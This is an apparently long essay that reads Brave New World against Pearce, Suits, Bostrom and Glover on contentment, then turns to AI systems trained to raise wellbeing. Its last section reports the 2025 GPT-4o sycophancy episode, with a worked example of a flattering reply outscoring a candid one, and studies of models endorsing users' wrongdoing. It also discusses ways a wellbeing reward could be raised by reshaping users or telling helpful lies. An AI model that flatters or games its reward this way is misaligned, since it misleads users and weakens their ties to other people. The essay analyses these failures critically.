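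Even if a mother's death does call for pain, the pain may not be good for her daughter. When the Council talks about the significance the dead deserve, the pain sounds more like something the daughter owes her mother, and people don't always benefit from giving others what they owe them. We can apply Hooker's sympathy test again. If a woman felt wonderful at her mother's funeral, many of us would be shocked, but we might not feel sorry for her. Anyone who is shocked without pitying her probably thinks she has failed her mother, and a hedonist could think so too.

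The Council also thinks she would lose something herself. Sorrow can make people wiser and kinder, and without discontent we might never try to improve. It quotes the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who wrote after his son's death that character is made in "the valley of suffering". But the Council says no sane person would choose sorrow for its lessons. Much of this argument is about what sorrow leads to, and that part would give people no reason to keep the sorrow if they could become as kind in some other way.

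An essay in The New Atlantis takes the chapter to show that intense happiness is inseparable from intense misery. If this means that we need lows to enjoy highs, Pearce has a good reply. People in chronic pain don't need happy interludes to know that they are suffering, and the rat with the lever doesn't need a low to appreciate the high. But it might mean that loving somebody involves being liable to suffer when they die. Pearce would then have to say that people can love deeply without being liable to suffer in this way, and there is nobody we could ask whether that is true.

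### Fukuyama, Kass and the contented cow

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama set out "to argue that [Aldous] Huxley was right", according to *The Body Shop* in The Nation. According to Boisvert's *All Too Human*, Fukuyama thinks that Prozac and Ritalin are already a kind of soma, allowing or forcing people to conform to a norm of vapid cheerfulness. In *sorry our souls just died* (2002), an excerpt from the book, Fukuyama denies that Huxley thought religion was the only way to understand what it means to be human. His own worry is political: he said in a Christianity Today interview, also titled *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), that if we change the essential nature of human beings, we change and perhaps destroy the basis on which we give them rights.

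In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass called the pursuit of perfection in body and mind the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology. Elsewhere he wrote that man would become "a contented cow" if he ever mastered his own nature, and referred readers to *Brave New World*.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks they misread the novel. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) says that the novel doesn't test human enhancement because its citizens haven't been enhanced. Most have some degree of deliberate brain damage, and the state has trained nearly all of them not to want to think for themselves. He calls this the "exact antithesis" of what he and other transhumanists propose, which is to let people extend their own abilities if they wish. He also points out that Kass gives no evidence that mastery of human nature must turn people into cows. As for rights, Western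 societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. Fukuyama might say that all these people already shared a human nature. But a person who is never miserable can still reason, make promises and be cheated, so it is hard to see why she should lose the right to vote.

Bostrom is right about the Epsilons and mostly right about Lenina, but his reply works less well for moods than for memory or intelligence. When we improve somebody's memory, we add an ability and take nothing away. Pearce would add the ability to feel new joys and take away the ability to be miserable. Most of us would be glad to lose that, as we would the ability to catch malaria. But the Council counts grief among the things a healthy person should be able to feel. Whether Pearce's change is an enhancement depends on whether the Council is right,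 so we can't defend the change by calling it an enhancement.

### When the choice is an adult's own

Suppose a woman of thirty reads Pearce, Kass and Augustine and decides to raise her moods. She keeps her job, her friends and her access to books. Almost the only faults of the World State that remain are that she has used a drug and that her feelings may not always fit what happens to her. Unlike Lenina, she can also compare her life now with her life before. Sally had lived without Prozac for forty-one years, so she knew what life without it was like when she flatly refused her doctor's suggestion to stop taking it for a time.

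Still, a drug that improves every mood will probably improve its user's opinion of the drug. Having the woman decide after a month back at her old moods might not settle the question, because she would feel ten points worse than she had got used to and might want her happiness back for the same reason that a smoker wants a cigarette. Her friends would be better placed to judge. If she still notices when they are upset and still admits when she is wrong, they have good evidence that her feelings respond to what happens around her.

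Her choice would also affect other people. About half the people in the pill experiment accepted the pill. If half the waiters in a city did, the rest would compete for jobs with colleagues who were never glum. The Council feared a society in which employers and colleges came to expect this of everyone. Even if nobody ordered the waiters to be cheerful, the reluctant ones might feel that they had little choice.

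McCormick doubts that Pearce's discoveries would reach everyone. He says that public medicine becomes universal only when withholding it is dangerous or expensive, or once it has become cheap, and by then the rich usually have something better. On the scale in the table, if the rich moved up ten points and the poor stayed where they were, the best day of a poor person's life would feel like the worst day of a rich person's. This would be a kind of caste system, though one that no Predestinator had planned.

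This is a strong objection to selling happiness only to the rich, but not to happiness itself, because unequal access to something is unfair only if it is worth having. In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom agrees that the remedy is wide access to enhancement.

McCormick therefore grants Pearce, for the sake of argument, that access would be universal, and raises another problem. He says that unhappy people often lead social change, and that we need to have experienced hardship to feel for others who suffer it. People who were always happy might retreat into private pleasures and do nothing about injustice. This argument has some merit, but comfortable people have fought injustice too. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, was a rich merchant's son. But he relied on evidence of what slaves had suffered, and he could imagine that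 suffering. Someone whose worst day was a +5 might understand the same evidence without seeing why it was urgent.

Even if Pearce could answer all this, the woman might reasonably decide not to bother. Brassington holds in *Bioscience and the Good Life* (2013) that nearly all future uses of bioscience to improve our lives are permissible, but that we can live well without many of the enhancements on offer. Someone with good friends and work she enjoys may have little reason to make herself happier, unless happiness is all that matters.

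### Parents who choose for their children

Pearce sees drugs as only a stopgap and eventually expects "designer babies" whose happiness their parents have arranged before birth. These children can't consent, and they will have no earlier moods to compare with the ones they get. Bostrom discusses two philosophers who objected to parents choosing their children's genes. Hans Jonas thought it would put later generations in bondage to the dead. Jürgen Habermas worried that people who knew someone had programmed them might not feel free, or equal to their programmers.

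Bostrom answers that if parents did not choose a child's genes, chance would, and that the child has as much control over her life either way. Genes that make her healthy and talented will increase that control by giving her more options. If she would rather be less intelligent than her parents made her, her own generation will know how to do that. He recalls that people once predicted terrible psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and were entirely wrong.

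These are good answers about health and intelligence. Moods are different because they affect how the child will judge what her parents did. A girl whose parents made her clever can use her cleverness to criticise them, but one whose parents made her happy may be less inclined to. How much less depends on what they chose. One couple might give their daughter the full range of moods from +5 to +15, and she could still notice unfairness, read Augustine and ask what she is missing. Another couple might choose a placid baby because they want to sleep at night and, later, to have an obedient child. They would be doing on a small scale what the Hatchery does, making a person to suit somebody else.

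McCormick expects social pressure to influence such choices, as it already does when people have cosmetic surgery to make their noses and eyelids fit a fashionable ideal. He also asks who will decide which genes we have, since institutions might want a say "in the common good". A government that could choose its citizens' genes would have an obvious interest in making them placid.

Pearce would reply that parents who leave their child's moods to chance are also choosing for her. If they know that she will inherit severe depression and could safely prevent it, he has a very strong case. His case gets weaker as the child's prospects improve, because parents don't seem cruel for letting their daughter have ordinary bad days like the ones they had themselves.

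But Pearce predicts that deliberately re-creating today's normal range of moods may one day be illegal, because people will think it cruel and immoral. If the law applied to adults as well as babies, a woman who wanted to grieve for her mother as Augustine grieved for his would need permission. Pearce also thinks that if people stop ageing, couples won't be able to decide on their own whether to have children, since the planet would soon be full. A government would then decide who could have children and limit how bad those children could feel.

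## Free societies in which nothing needs doing

A woman who raises her moods with a drug still has a job, and other people would go without something if she stopped doing it. Suppose machines could do everyone's work, including hers, better than people can. She is free, well informed and unconditioned, but nobody needs her to do anything. John told Mustapha Mond that nothing in the World State "costs enough". He might say the same about her society, although it has no castes, banned books or soma.

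### The Grasshopper's Utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits described a free society in which nothing needs doing in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper plays all summer while an ant works, and has no food when winter comes. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains that people in Suits's Utopia can get a beautiful house, an ideal lover or a complete understanding of the universe by snapping their fingers. Suits thought they would spend their time playing games.

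Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone can understand without knowing golf. The rules forbid the easiest way, which is to carry the ball there, and she accepts them because she wants to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. In a later talk, Suits imagined a football team that slaughters its opponents so that it can score touchdowns whenever it likes, at which point it is no longer playing football.

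By this definition, a Utopian who builds a house with a hammer and saw is playing a game, because he could have made the house by snapping his fingers. Suits expected people to tire of travelling and lying on beaches, and to take up carpentry and science for the challenge.

But he gave the story a strange ending, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Some of the inhabitants decide that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. Eventually they outlaw the computers' work. After a time everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and plays games only in between.

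Once the computers are illegal, the carpenters are necessary, because anyone with a leaking roof has to wait for a carpenter. The inhabitants have made their belief true by giving up something useful. Mond does much the same when he leaves labour-saving inventions unused after the unrest over the four-hour day in Ireland. He wants to keep other people busy, while Suits's inhabitants want a sense of purpose for themselves. But their law also binds neighbours who were happy to let the computers do the work.

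The ending raises the question of whether the inhabitants had any good reason to be dissatisfied in the first place.

### What a hard task is worth when nobody needs it

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka argues that games can give people a real good, achievement, even if the results are trivial. He argues that difficulty makes reaching a goal an achievement, so building up a business counts as one and, for most people, tying a shoelace doesn't.

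Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way to measure this. Each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a carpenter cuts four joints, uses two in each of two frames, and fits the frames together to make a shed. The joints score 1 each, the frames 3 each and the shed 7, which makes 17. Seven unrelated odd jobs would score only 7, and a shed that appeared when he snapped his fingers would score 1. Hurka adds that we may want to give little credit for repetition, in which case hammering in ten thousand nails would add little to the carpenter's score.

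The carpenter also really builds the shed, which he could not do in Nozick's experience machine. If he loves carpentry for its difficulty, Hurka counts that love as a further good.

A hedonist will say that games are good because they are fun. Hurka replies that fun doesn't explain why we admire people who play well, or why players feel proud. His reply isn't decisive, since we also admire people for sacrifices that did them no good. But suppose a woman's opponents have secretly let her win at chess for thirty years. She has had as much fun as a real champion, but most of us would pity her, as we would Nozick's deceived artist.

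John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life*, a later paper, defends a view that includes both. Tasioulas can say that someone who loves tennis but is hopeless at it still gets the main benefit, while on Hurka's account that person gets rather little. Either way, Suits's Utopia has plenty of what makes games good.

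Hurka admits that people in such a society also lack the chance to do good that needs doing. A Utopian could go through every step of treating a patient, but if a button would have cured the patient anyway, she hasn't saved anybody. Hurka thinks an activity is better in itself when it succeeds in producing something good, which is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. G. E. Moore noticed a similar problem with compassion. He thought compassion for real pain was better than compassion for imaginary pain, but that the best possible world would contain no real pain.

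Hurka still thinks a world like Suits's could be better on balance than any world where people's work is useful. That seems right, because a patient who is about to be cured at the push of a button has no reason to wish that the cure were a surgeon's difficult achievement instead.

### The train driver and the robot

Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, looks at the same problem from the worker's side. He supposes that machines and fair sharing provide the goods and incomes that now come from work, and asks what else people want from it. They like working with others, expressing themselves and doing tasks that stretch them. He quotes a car-park attendant known as "Lovin' Al the Wizard", who was proud that he could swing any car into its space in one go.

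People also want their work to make a difference. Glover imagines a train driver whose union saves his job when a robot takes over the train. The driver still operates his levers, but the robot has an identical set, and whenever the settings differ, the robot's override his. Glover thinks this would be intolerable, because the driver's work changes nothing and isn't interesting enough to do as a sport.

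Being replaceable is often not so depressing, because what you do still saves others work. If you help your friends shovel snow, they could have cleared it without you, but you have left them less to do. If one laboratory hadn't made a discovery, another probably would have, but the second is now free to work on something else. Once machines can do everything, people lose this consolation too. Glover suggests that machines could find the urgent cures while people kept fields like astronomy as an intellectual sport.

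Chess partly supports his hope. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still study openings and follow human tournaments. But chess players never thought anyone needed their wins, so they had less to get over than a doctor would if her diagnoses became only a sport.

Glover uses Sisyphus, condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, to distinguish replaceable work from futile work. We could give Sisyphus a compulsive desire to roll stones, but if he would rather be rid of the desire, he is still trapped. We could then use genetic engineering to make him glad to have it, like an Epsilon who loves his broom. His life would no longer be futile in the same way, but Glover sees little reason to become like him.

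Suits's carpenter is in a better position than any Sisyphus, since nobody has tampered with him and his work takes skill. But his reason for taking it up may still be a problem. Pascal thought people hunted and gambled mainly to avoid thinking about their wretched condition. If all our motives were like that, Glover says, our activities would be no more desirable than taking an aspirin for a headache, and we would be no worse off unconscious. This applies to a carpenter who builds only because he is bored with the beach, but not to one who started out of boredom and came to love the work, as many people who take up gardening when they retire seem to do.

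### When even practice is pointless

Suits's carpenter still has to learn to use a saw. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which safe and very advanced AI has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, he wouldn't have to do those things either.

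Bostrom's utopias form a series, in which people need to do less and less for themselves.

| Kind of utopia | What has changed | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Better-run society | Governments share things out fairly | Work, and cope with scarcity and illness |
| Post-scarcity | There is plenty for everyone | Some work |
| Post-work | Machines do all the jobs | Study to learn, and exercise to keep fit |
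| Post-instrumental | Machines can also give people knowledge and fitness | Nothing practical |
| Plastic | People can also reshape their own minds and bodies at will | Nothing practical |

*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most earlier writers imagined only "shallow" utopias, which still have problems but handle them better. Bostrom also divides redundancy into shallow and deep, according to *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton's (2024) review of his book. People face shallow redundancy when machines have taken their jobs, and Bostrom's remedy is to educate them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation in their leisure. They face deep redundancy when even self-improvement is pointless, because tiny robots condition their bodies while they sleep and an AI system can edit a language into their brains.

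The Independent reports that Bostrom answers deep redundancy with "five rings of defence" against futility. People could have intense pleasure, and enhanced minds would let them appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics far better than we can. They could also have "artificial purpose", the kind climbers find in Everest, which nobody needs to climb. AI systems could design challenges to suit each person.

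Another defence, "sociocultural entanglement", seems more promising because it gives people something to do that a machine can't do for them. A man might knit a scarf for his sister. A machine could knit a better one, but she wants one that he made. The scarf also differs from a round of golf because she will be disappointed if he doesn't finish it. Forty years earlier, Glover had similarly predicted that relationships would be almost the only place where people were still irreplaceable.

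Bostrom also considers whether redundant people's lives could be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to aim at the good and produce something valuable, which people in deep utopia couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. Hammerton finds this discussion effective but incomplete. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, and he doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who similarly complains that the book surveys possible answers without choosing one.

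Metz's condition may be too strict for lives as a whole, since a woman who spends her last ten years listening to music and enjoying her grandchildren hasn't obviously stopped living meaningfully. But earlier she raised their mother, who would have gone hungry without her, and she might not be content to have lived her whole life the way she spent those last ten years.

In a plastic utopia, people who were disappointed at not being useful could remove their wish to be useful. They would then be rather like the happy Sisyphus, except that they had chosen to change themselves. Someone who thinks that usefulness is good for people whether or not they want it will say that they are still worse off without it, even though they no longer feel disappointed.

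### What John wants

In his argument with Mond, John seems to want several different things. He accuses the World State of getting rid of everything unpleasant "instead of learning to put up with it". He then quotes Hamlet on soldiers who face death and danger "even for an eggshell", and asks whether there isn't something in living dangerously. (When he told Henry Foster that nothing cost enough, Henry protested that the new Conditioning Centre had cost twelve and a half million dollars.)

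John may want difficulty, real stakes or suffering itself. A task is difficult if it takes effort and skill, and it has real stakes if something important, such as a person's safety, depends on the result. A chess problem can be difficult without stakes or suffering. Reading the label on a jar is easy but has high stakes for someone with a severe allergy. A toothache is suffering that doesn't come from doing anything difficult or important. In John's story about the Girl of Mátsaki, hoeing a garden isn't especially difficult, but the young man gets badly bitten and has a marriage at stake.

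Suppose a woman is climbing a hard rock face with a rescue drone overhead. The drone never helps her up, but if she slips, it will catch her before she falls a metre. The climb is as difficult as it would be without the drone, and her fingers are just as cold. She will probably be less frightened, but most of the physical suffering remains. The drone removes the danger but not every stake, since she can still fail to reach the top and be bitterly disappointed.

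Some climbers would say the drone had ruined the climb. In a free society they could send it home, just as some climbers today choose to go without ropes. So people in a society where nothing needs doing could still choose danger as well as difficulty. Suits's carpenters could refuse the computers' help without a law forcing everyone else to refuse it.

Suppose, though, that she is climbing to reach an injured man on a ledge, and the drone could have him in hospital in ten minutes. If she climbs anyway, the climb can still be difficult, painful and even dangerous, but he doesn't need her to make it. She could make him need her by sending the drone away, but that would be monstrous, because she may give up her own safety to make the climb matter more, but not his.

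A contented society mostly has to do without this kind of stake. People can save lives only where lives are in danger, and feed the hungry only where people are hungry. A society could keep smaller needs, such as the sister's wish for a scarf, and still be content in the ordinary sense. But if it satisfied every wish immediately, the sister would never have to wait for her brother to finish.

### What the World State withholds

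Difficulty is different, because the World State could allow it and chooses not to. Mond says it would upset the whole social order if people started "doing things on their own". Helmholtz could write hard poems and Mond could do hard physics without making anyone hungry. The state forbids both because its rulers fear what they might lead to.

The World State also denies its citizens danger. They can't choose to climb a mountain without protection, and they get the adrenaline instead from a monthly dose of artificial fear and rage.

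| | With the drone overhead | In the World State | In a free society where nothing needs doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Unchanged | Mostly withheld | There for anyone who wants it |
| Danger to oneself | Gone, unless she sends the drone home | Withheld | There for anyone who refuses help |
| Other people's need for one's work | None, if the drone can do the rescue | Some, partly kept up on purpose | Very little |
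| Suffering | Cold and tiredness remain | Soma removes most of it | Some that people choose, and some that they can't avoid |

Unlike Suits's Utopia, the World State has work that needs doing. Lenina forgets whether she has given an embryo its injection, and a man's life depends on whether she has. Her work is easy but it matters, unlike the hard work of the carpenter in Utopia. If John objected only to the lack of stakes, he ought to prefer Lenina's job to the carpenter's, and it is hard to imagine that he would. That suggests he cares a good deal about difficulty, and perhaps about choosing it for oneself.

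Glover makes the same point about what Mond withholds by imagining that Stone Age people were offered the happiest life they could conceive of if they gave up all further intellectual and emotional development. We can see that accepting would have been a disaster, because we know about things they couldn't have imagined. Mond has accepted a version of this offer on everyone's behalf. A free society where machines do the work doesn't have to accept it, since its members can go on learning even if a computer already has the answer. Contentment might make them lazy, though Pearce expects happy people to be more energetic.

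A contented society can still contain some suffering. People accept blisters, stage fright and lost chess matches as part of things they want to do, and they can feel some grief while being content with their lives as a whole. But a society can't contain a great deal of misery that nobody wants and remain contented. John might miss that misery, but he could still whip himself at his lighthouse, and a free society could keep the sightseers away. If he objected that this isn't enough, he would have to say that other people should suffer too, even those who don't want to.

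Being needed is harder to give up. A cancer specialist who has spent thirty years mastering her job might learn that a cheap new pill cures every patient. She may feel that she has lost the most important thing she did, and her friends may reasonably feel sorry for her. But she would have no excuse for hiding the pill, and a good doctor would start prescribing it immediately.

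## AI systems trained to raise people's wellbeing

People who lose their jobs to machines will need something else to do with their lives, and many people already ask chatbots for advice on how to spend theirs. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Users ask them for help with coding and recipes, but also with bad marriages, career decisions and quarrels with friends. A developer could try to train a model to improve these users' wellbeing.

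*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for language models optimised for wellbeing. It describes how developers usually train a model to be helpful. Raters compare several replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes replies like it more likely. This works well for code, because the rater can check whether it runs, but less well when a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, because the reply that pleases him may not help him.

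AI systems trained to raise wellbeing lack most of the World State's features. A chatbot can't stunt an embryo or assign anyone to a caste, and users can stop talking to it without police intervening. But a system that talks to someone every day could gradually shape what she wants. It could soften truths that upset her, or write a difficult letter to her father when she would have learned something from writing it herself. Lenina heard her slogans while she was asleep, whereas an adult user is awake, can argue and has other people to ask. However, a chatbot can tailor its words to one person, while every Beta heard the same recording.

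The World State also has Controllers who decide what people should like. But a model trained on people's preferences can learn to please them instead of giving good advice even if nobody at the company wants it to, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of the model praising obviously bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius. In another, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. These replies are examples of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to put flattering or agreeing with its user ahead of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

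On 2 May, OpenAI reported that it had combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9.

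| | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Score on the main signal alone | Score at 60% main signal, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.2 |

Training favours the candid reply when it uses only the main signal, but favours the flattering one once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for 40 per cent. This happens even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

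Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to treat problems like this as a reason to block future releases.

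OpenAI behaved better than Mond would have, because it withdrew the update within days and told the public what had gone wrong. But its users' approval was about as informative as Lenina's claim that everybody is happy now. Even a hedonist has no reason to trust thumbs-up ratings, because someone can enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant and then be miserable for two years as he loses his savings on it.

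### What flattery does to a quarrel

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied these effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared eleven language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving somebody or breaking the law. Some of the cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster about half the time.

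Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. Some participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a model's reply, and others discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. The researchers compared flattering replies with ones that didn't simply take the participant's side. People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or mend the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

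A company that trained its model on these participants' ratings would therefore reward the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The study measured what people intended just after a conversation, so we don't know from it how many friendships ended. It also doesn't show that the flattered participants were worse off, since some may only have avoided an awkward phone call. But the friend who was owed an apology may have lost something, and that friend doesn't rate the model's replies.

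*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a longer trial, in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave people chatbots with different levels of sycophancy for three weeks. People given the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social life and more likely to return to the chatbot. The trial included a group that used no AI, but the researchers mainly reported the difference between neutral and sycophantic chatbots, so we learn more about the effects of flattery than about the effects of chatbots in general.

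If three weeks of conversation with an agreeable chatbot make people enjoy their friends less, the chatbot has changed what they enjoy. The change is tiny compared with what the World State's nurseries do to a baby, but it happens in a similar way, because nobody gave these people a reason to think less of their friends.

Advice without much flattery may not help either. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice doesn't improve their wellbeing.

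### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew the April update but kept GPT-4o until August 2025, when it moved ChatGPT's users to a newer model, GPT-5. Many found GPT-5 cold, and they protested so strongly that the company gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was heartbreaking to hear from users who had never had anyone else support them. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and people protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was hundreds of thousands of people.

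This resembles the hospital scene in Brave New World, where the Deltas attack John for throwing away their soma, though the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o's users, many of whom could explain what the model had done for them, such as keeping them company through an illness. Still, people's attachment to something built to please them is poor evidence that it is good for them. Nor does their grief at losing it show that it was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends.

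The grief can be severe. Ruan and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a woman in love with a ChatGPT companion that lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, or about once a week. Each time, she grieved and cried with friends as if after a break-up. They also cite Muldoon and Parke, who warn that a heavily dependent user might find an update traumatic, like losing a loved one. So a company can hurt its users by making a model more candid, even if it means to help them. Members of Walden Two were free to leave, but that freedom would not protect users from a change the company makes.

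China's rules on human-like AI services, which address such attachments, took effect on 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China told providers not to design their services to replace social contact or make users dependent. The draft also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to give them an easy way to stop. Shortly before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents.

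An adult can ignore a reminder to take a break and keep talking, so that part of the draft hardly restricts anyone. People who lose a custom agent have no such choice. The Chinese government also goes well beyond protecting users from dependence. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that it legally requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. For anyone who dislikes Mond's control over what people read, that requirement is more worrying than a reminder to take a break.

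### Four proposals from 2026

Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary chatbot as it is for tasks like coding. They want providers to add at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. The model would be judged by whether users later made progress towards their goals, got on better with people or had fewer regrets. Researchers would ask volunteers days or weeks later how things had gone, and could also use established life-satisfaction questionnaires.

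Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If she hears it every day for weeks, it may stop her from facing the facts, but raters who see one reply at a time won't notice this. Training could instead compare whole conversations by how they turned out, though somebody would have to wait for the results and collect them. An easier method would be to score each reply on whether it does things that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty.

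To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose between a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her and a coach that challenges her. The coach would have to explain its objections in terms of her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels could still steer her. But this is far from the World State, because a user who chose a strict coach and can dismiss it has little reason to object to its strictness.

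Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human and ecological flourishing as well as avoid harm. They think a good life combines pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of goods and the exercise of human capacities. John would like this group best of the four, because they say that a flourishing life may include struggle and sometimes even suffering.

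They would judge a system partly by whether it makes people more capable or more dependent on it. A model that writes a student's essay saves her an evening's work, but one that helps her write it, so that she needs less help with the next, would score higher on their measures, which include autonomy, skill and resilience. Because long studies are hard to run, they suggest looking for earlier signs, such as whether she feels more competent or has begun to act on considered wants instead of impulses. Their approach would preserve some of the effort that a helpful machine might otherwise remove.

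They guard against paternalism by having users and communities decide what counts as flourishing. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to hold her to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition". They would also like many organisations to offer different versions, so that a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. But the child would not have consented to the package her parent chose. A girl who learned everything from one package would be closer to the Beta in the nursery than to an adult who hires a coach, and her best protection would be teachers and friends who disagreed with it.

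In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) put less trust in what people prefer. They would train AI systems to be competent and judge competence by results that researchers specify in advance. For example, a business plan is good if the business survives, and medical advice is good if the patient gets better. The user's goal determines which result counts. The system would also have to be accurate, honest and lawful, whatever the local majority prefers. Within those limits, they would let it adapt to people's different values.

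Kazeev and Phan point out that training a system for good results would teach it to tell helpful lies. A patient may be more likely to take his pills if the model exaggerates how well they work. A runner may finish her marathon training because the model overstated her chances. They call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since a sycophantic system deceives people to win their approval and a paternalistic one deceives them to get good results.

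Kazeev and Phan's solution is to make honesty a fixed limit instead of one more thing to weigh. If honesty were another column in the table of candid and flattering replies, a flattering reply that did enough good could still score highest. They would delete the row for any reply that contained a lie before adding up the scores.

This rules out a lot, but it still allows conditioning. The nurses who frighten Delta babies away from books don't tell them anything false. Kazeev and Phan let a system choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, as an honest doctor does. But a doctor sees a patient only a few times a year, and a system that chose what to emphasise every day for ten years could change a person's ambitions without saying anything false.

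Ruan and colleagues want to judge AI by its effect on six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine questionnaires with records, such as how often people are off sick. They define the "Return on Flourishing" of a project as the change in flourishing divided by the resources it uses:

RoF = ΔF / C

Ruan and colleagues imagine a firm that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers have less autonomy, less security and less sense that their work is meaningful. Despite the gains, Ruan and colleagues would have the firm redesign the jobs, for example by letting workers keep making real decisions.

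Dividing by cost can favour a cheap intervention over one that does more good. Suppose a youth club raises a neighbourhood's flourishing by 2 points and costs 100 units of money, while a flattering chatbot raises it by 1 point and costs 1 unit. The youth club's return is 0.02 and the chatbot's is 1, or fifty times as much. Soma would do very well on this measure, because it is cheap and works quickly. Ruan and colleagues therefore add the conditions that no kind of wellbeing may fall below an agreed threshold and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and they say that the people affected should help set these limits. They say that their measure isn't ready for use as an AI system's reward, although they also give a formula in which flourishing gradually replaces profit or engagement as the thing to maximise.

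Huxley and the experience machine don't appear in any of the four arguments. Paternalism is a serious concern in all four, and Anderson, Laukkonen and Kazeev, each writing with colleagues, discuss it at some length. But paternalism usually means overriding what people want, and nobody needs to override what a contented Epsilon wants. Laukkonen and colleagues come closest to Huxley's problem when they say that technology shapes people's preferences, which makes preferences a poor target.

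### Raising the score by changing the person

Any measure of how well someone's life is going depends on both the person and her circumstances. An AI system rewarded for raising the measure can do so by improving her circumstances or by changing her. It can do either without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score before.

| Target | How a system could score well by changing the person | Proposed safeguard |
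|---|---|---|
| Momentary ratings | Accustom her to praise, so that candour seems rude | Measure what happens weeks later (Anderson and colleagues) |
| Life satisfaction | Lower her idea of a good life | Measure several kinds of wellbeing, with a minimum for each (Ruan and colleagues) |
| Preferences she endorses on reflection | Supply the considerations she reflects on | Forbid deception, however useful (Kazeev and Phan) |
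| A list of goods | Make her feel autonomous or well connected | Use observations as well as what she reports (Ruan and colleagues) |
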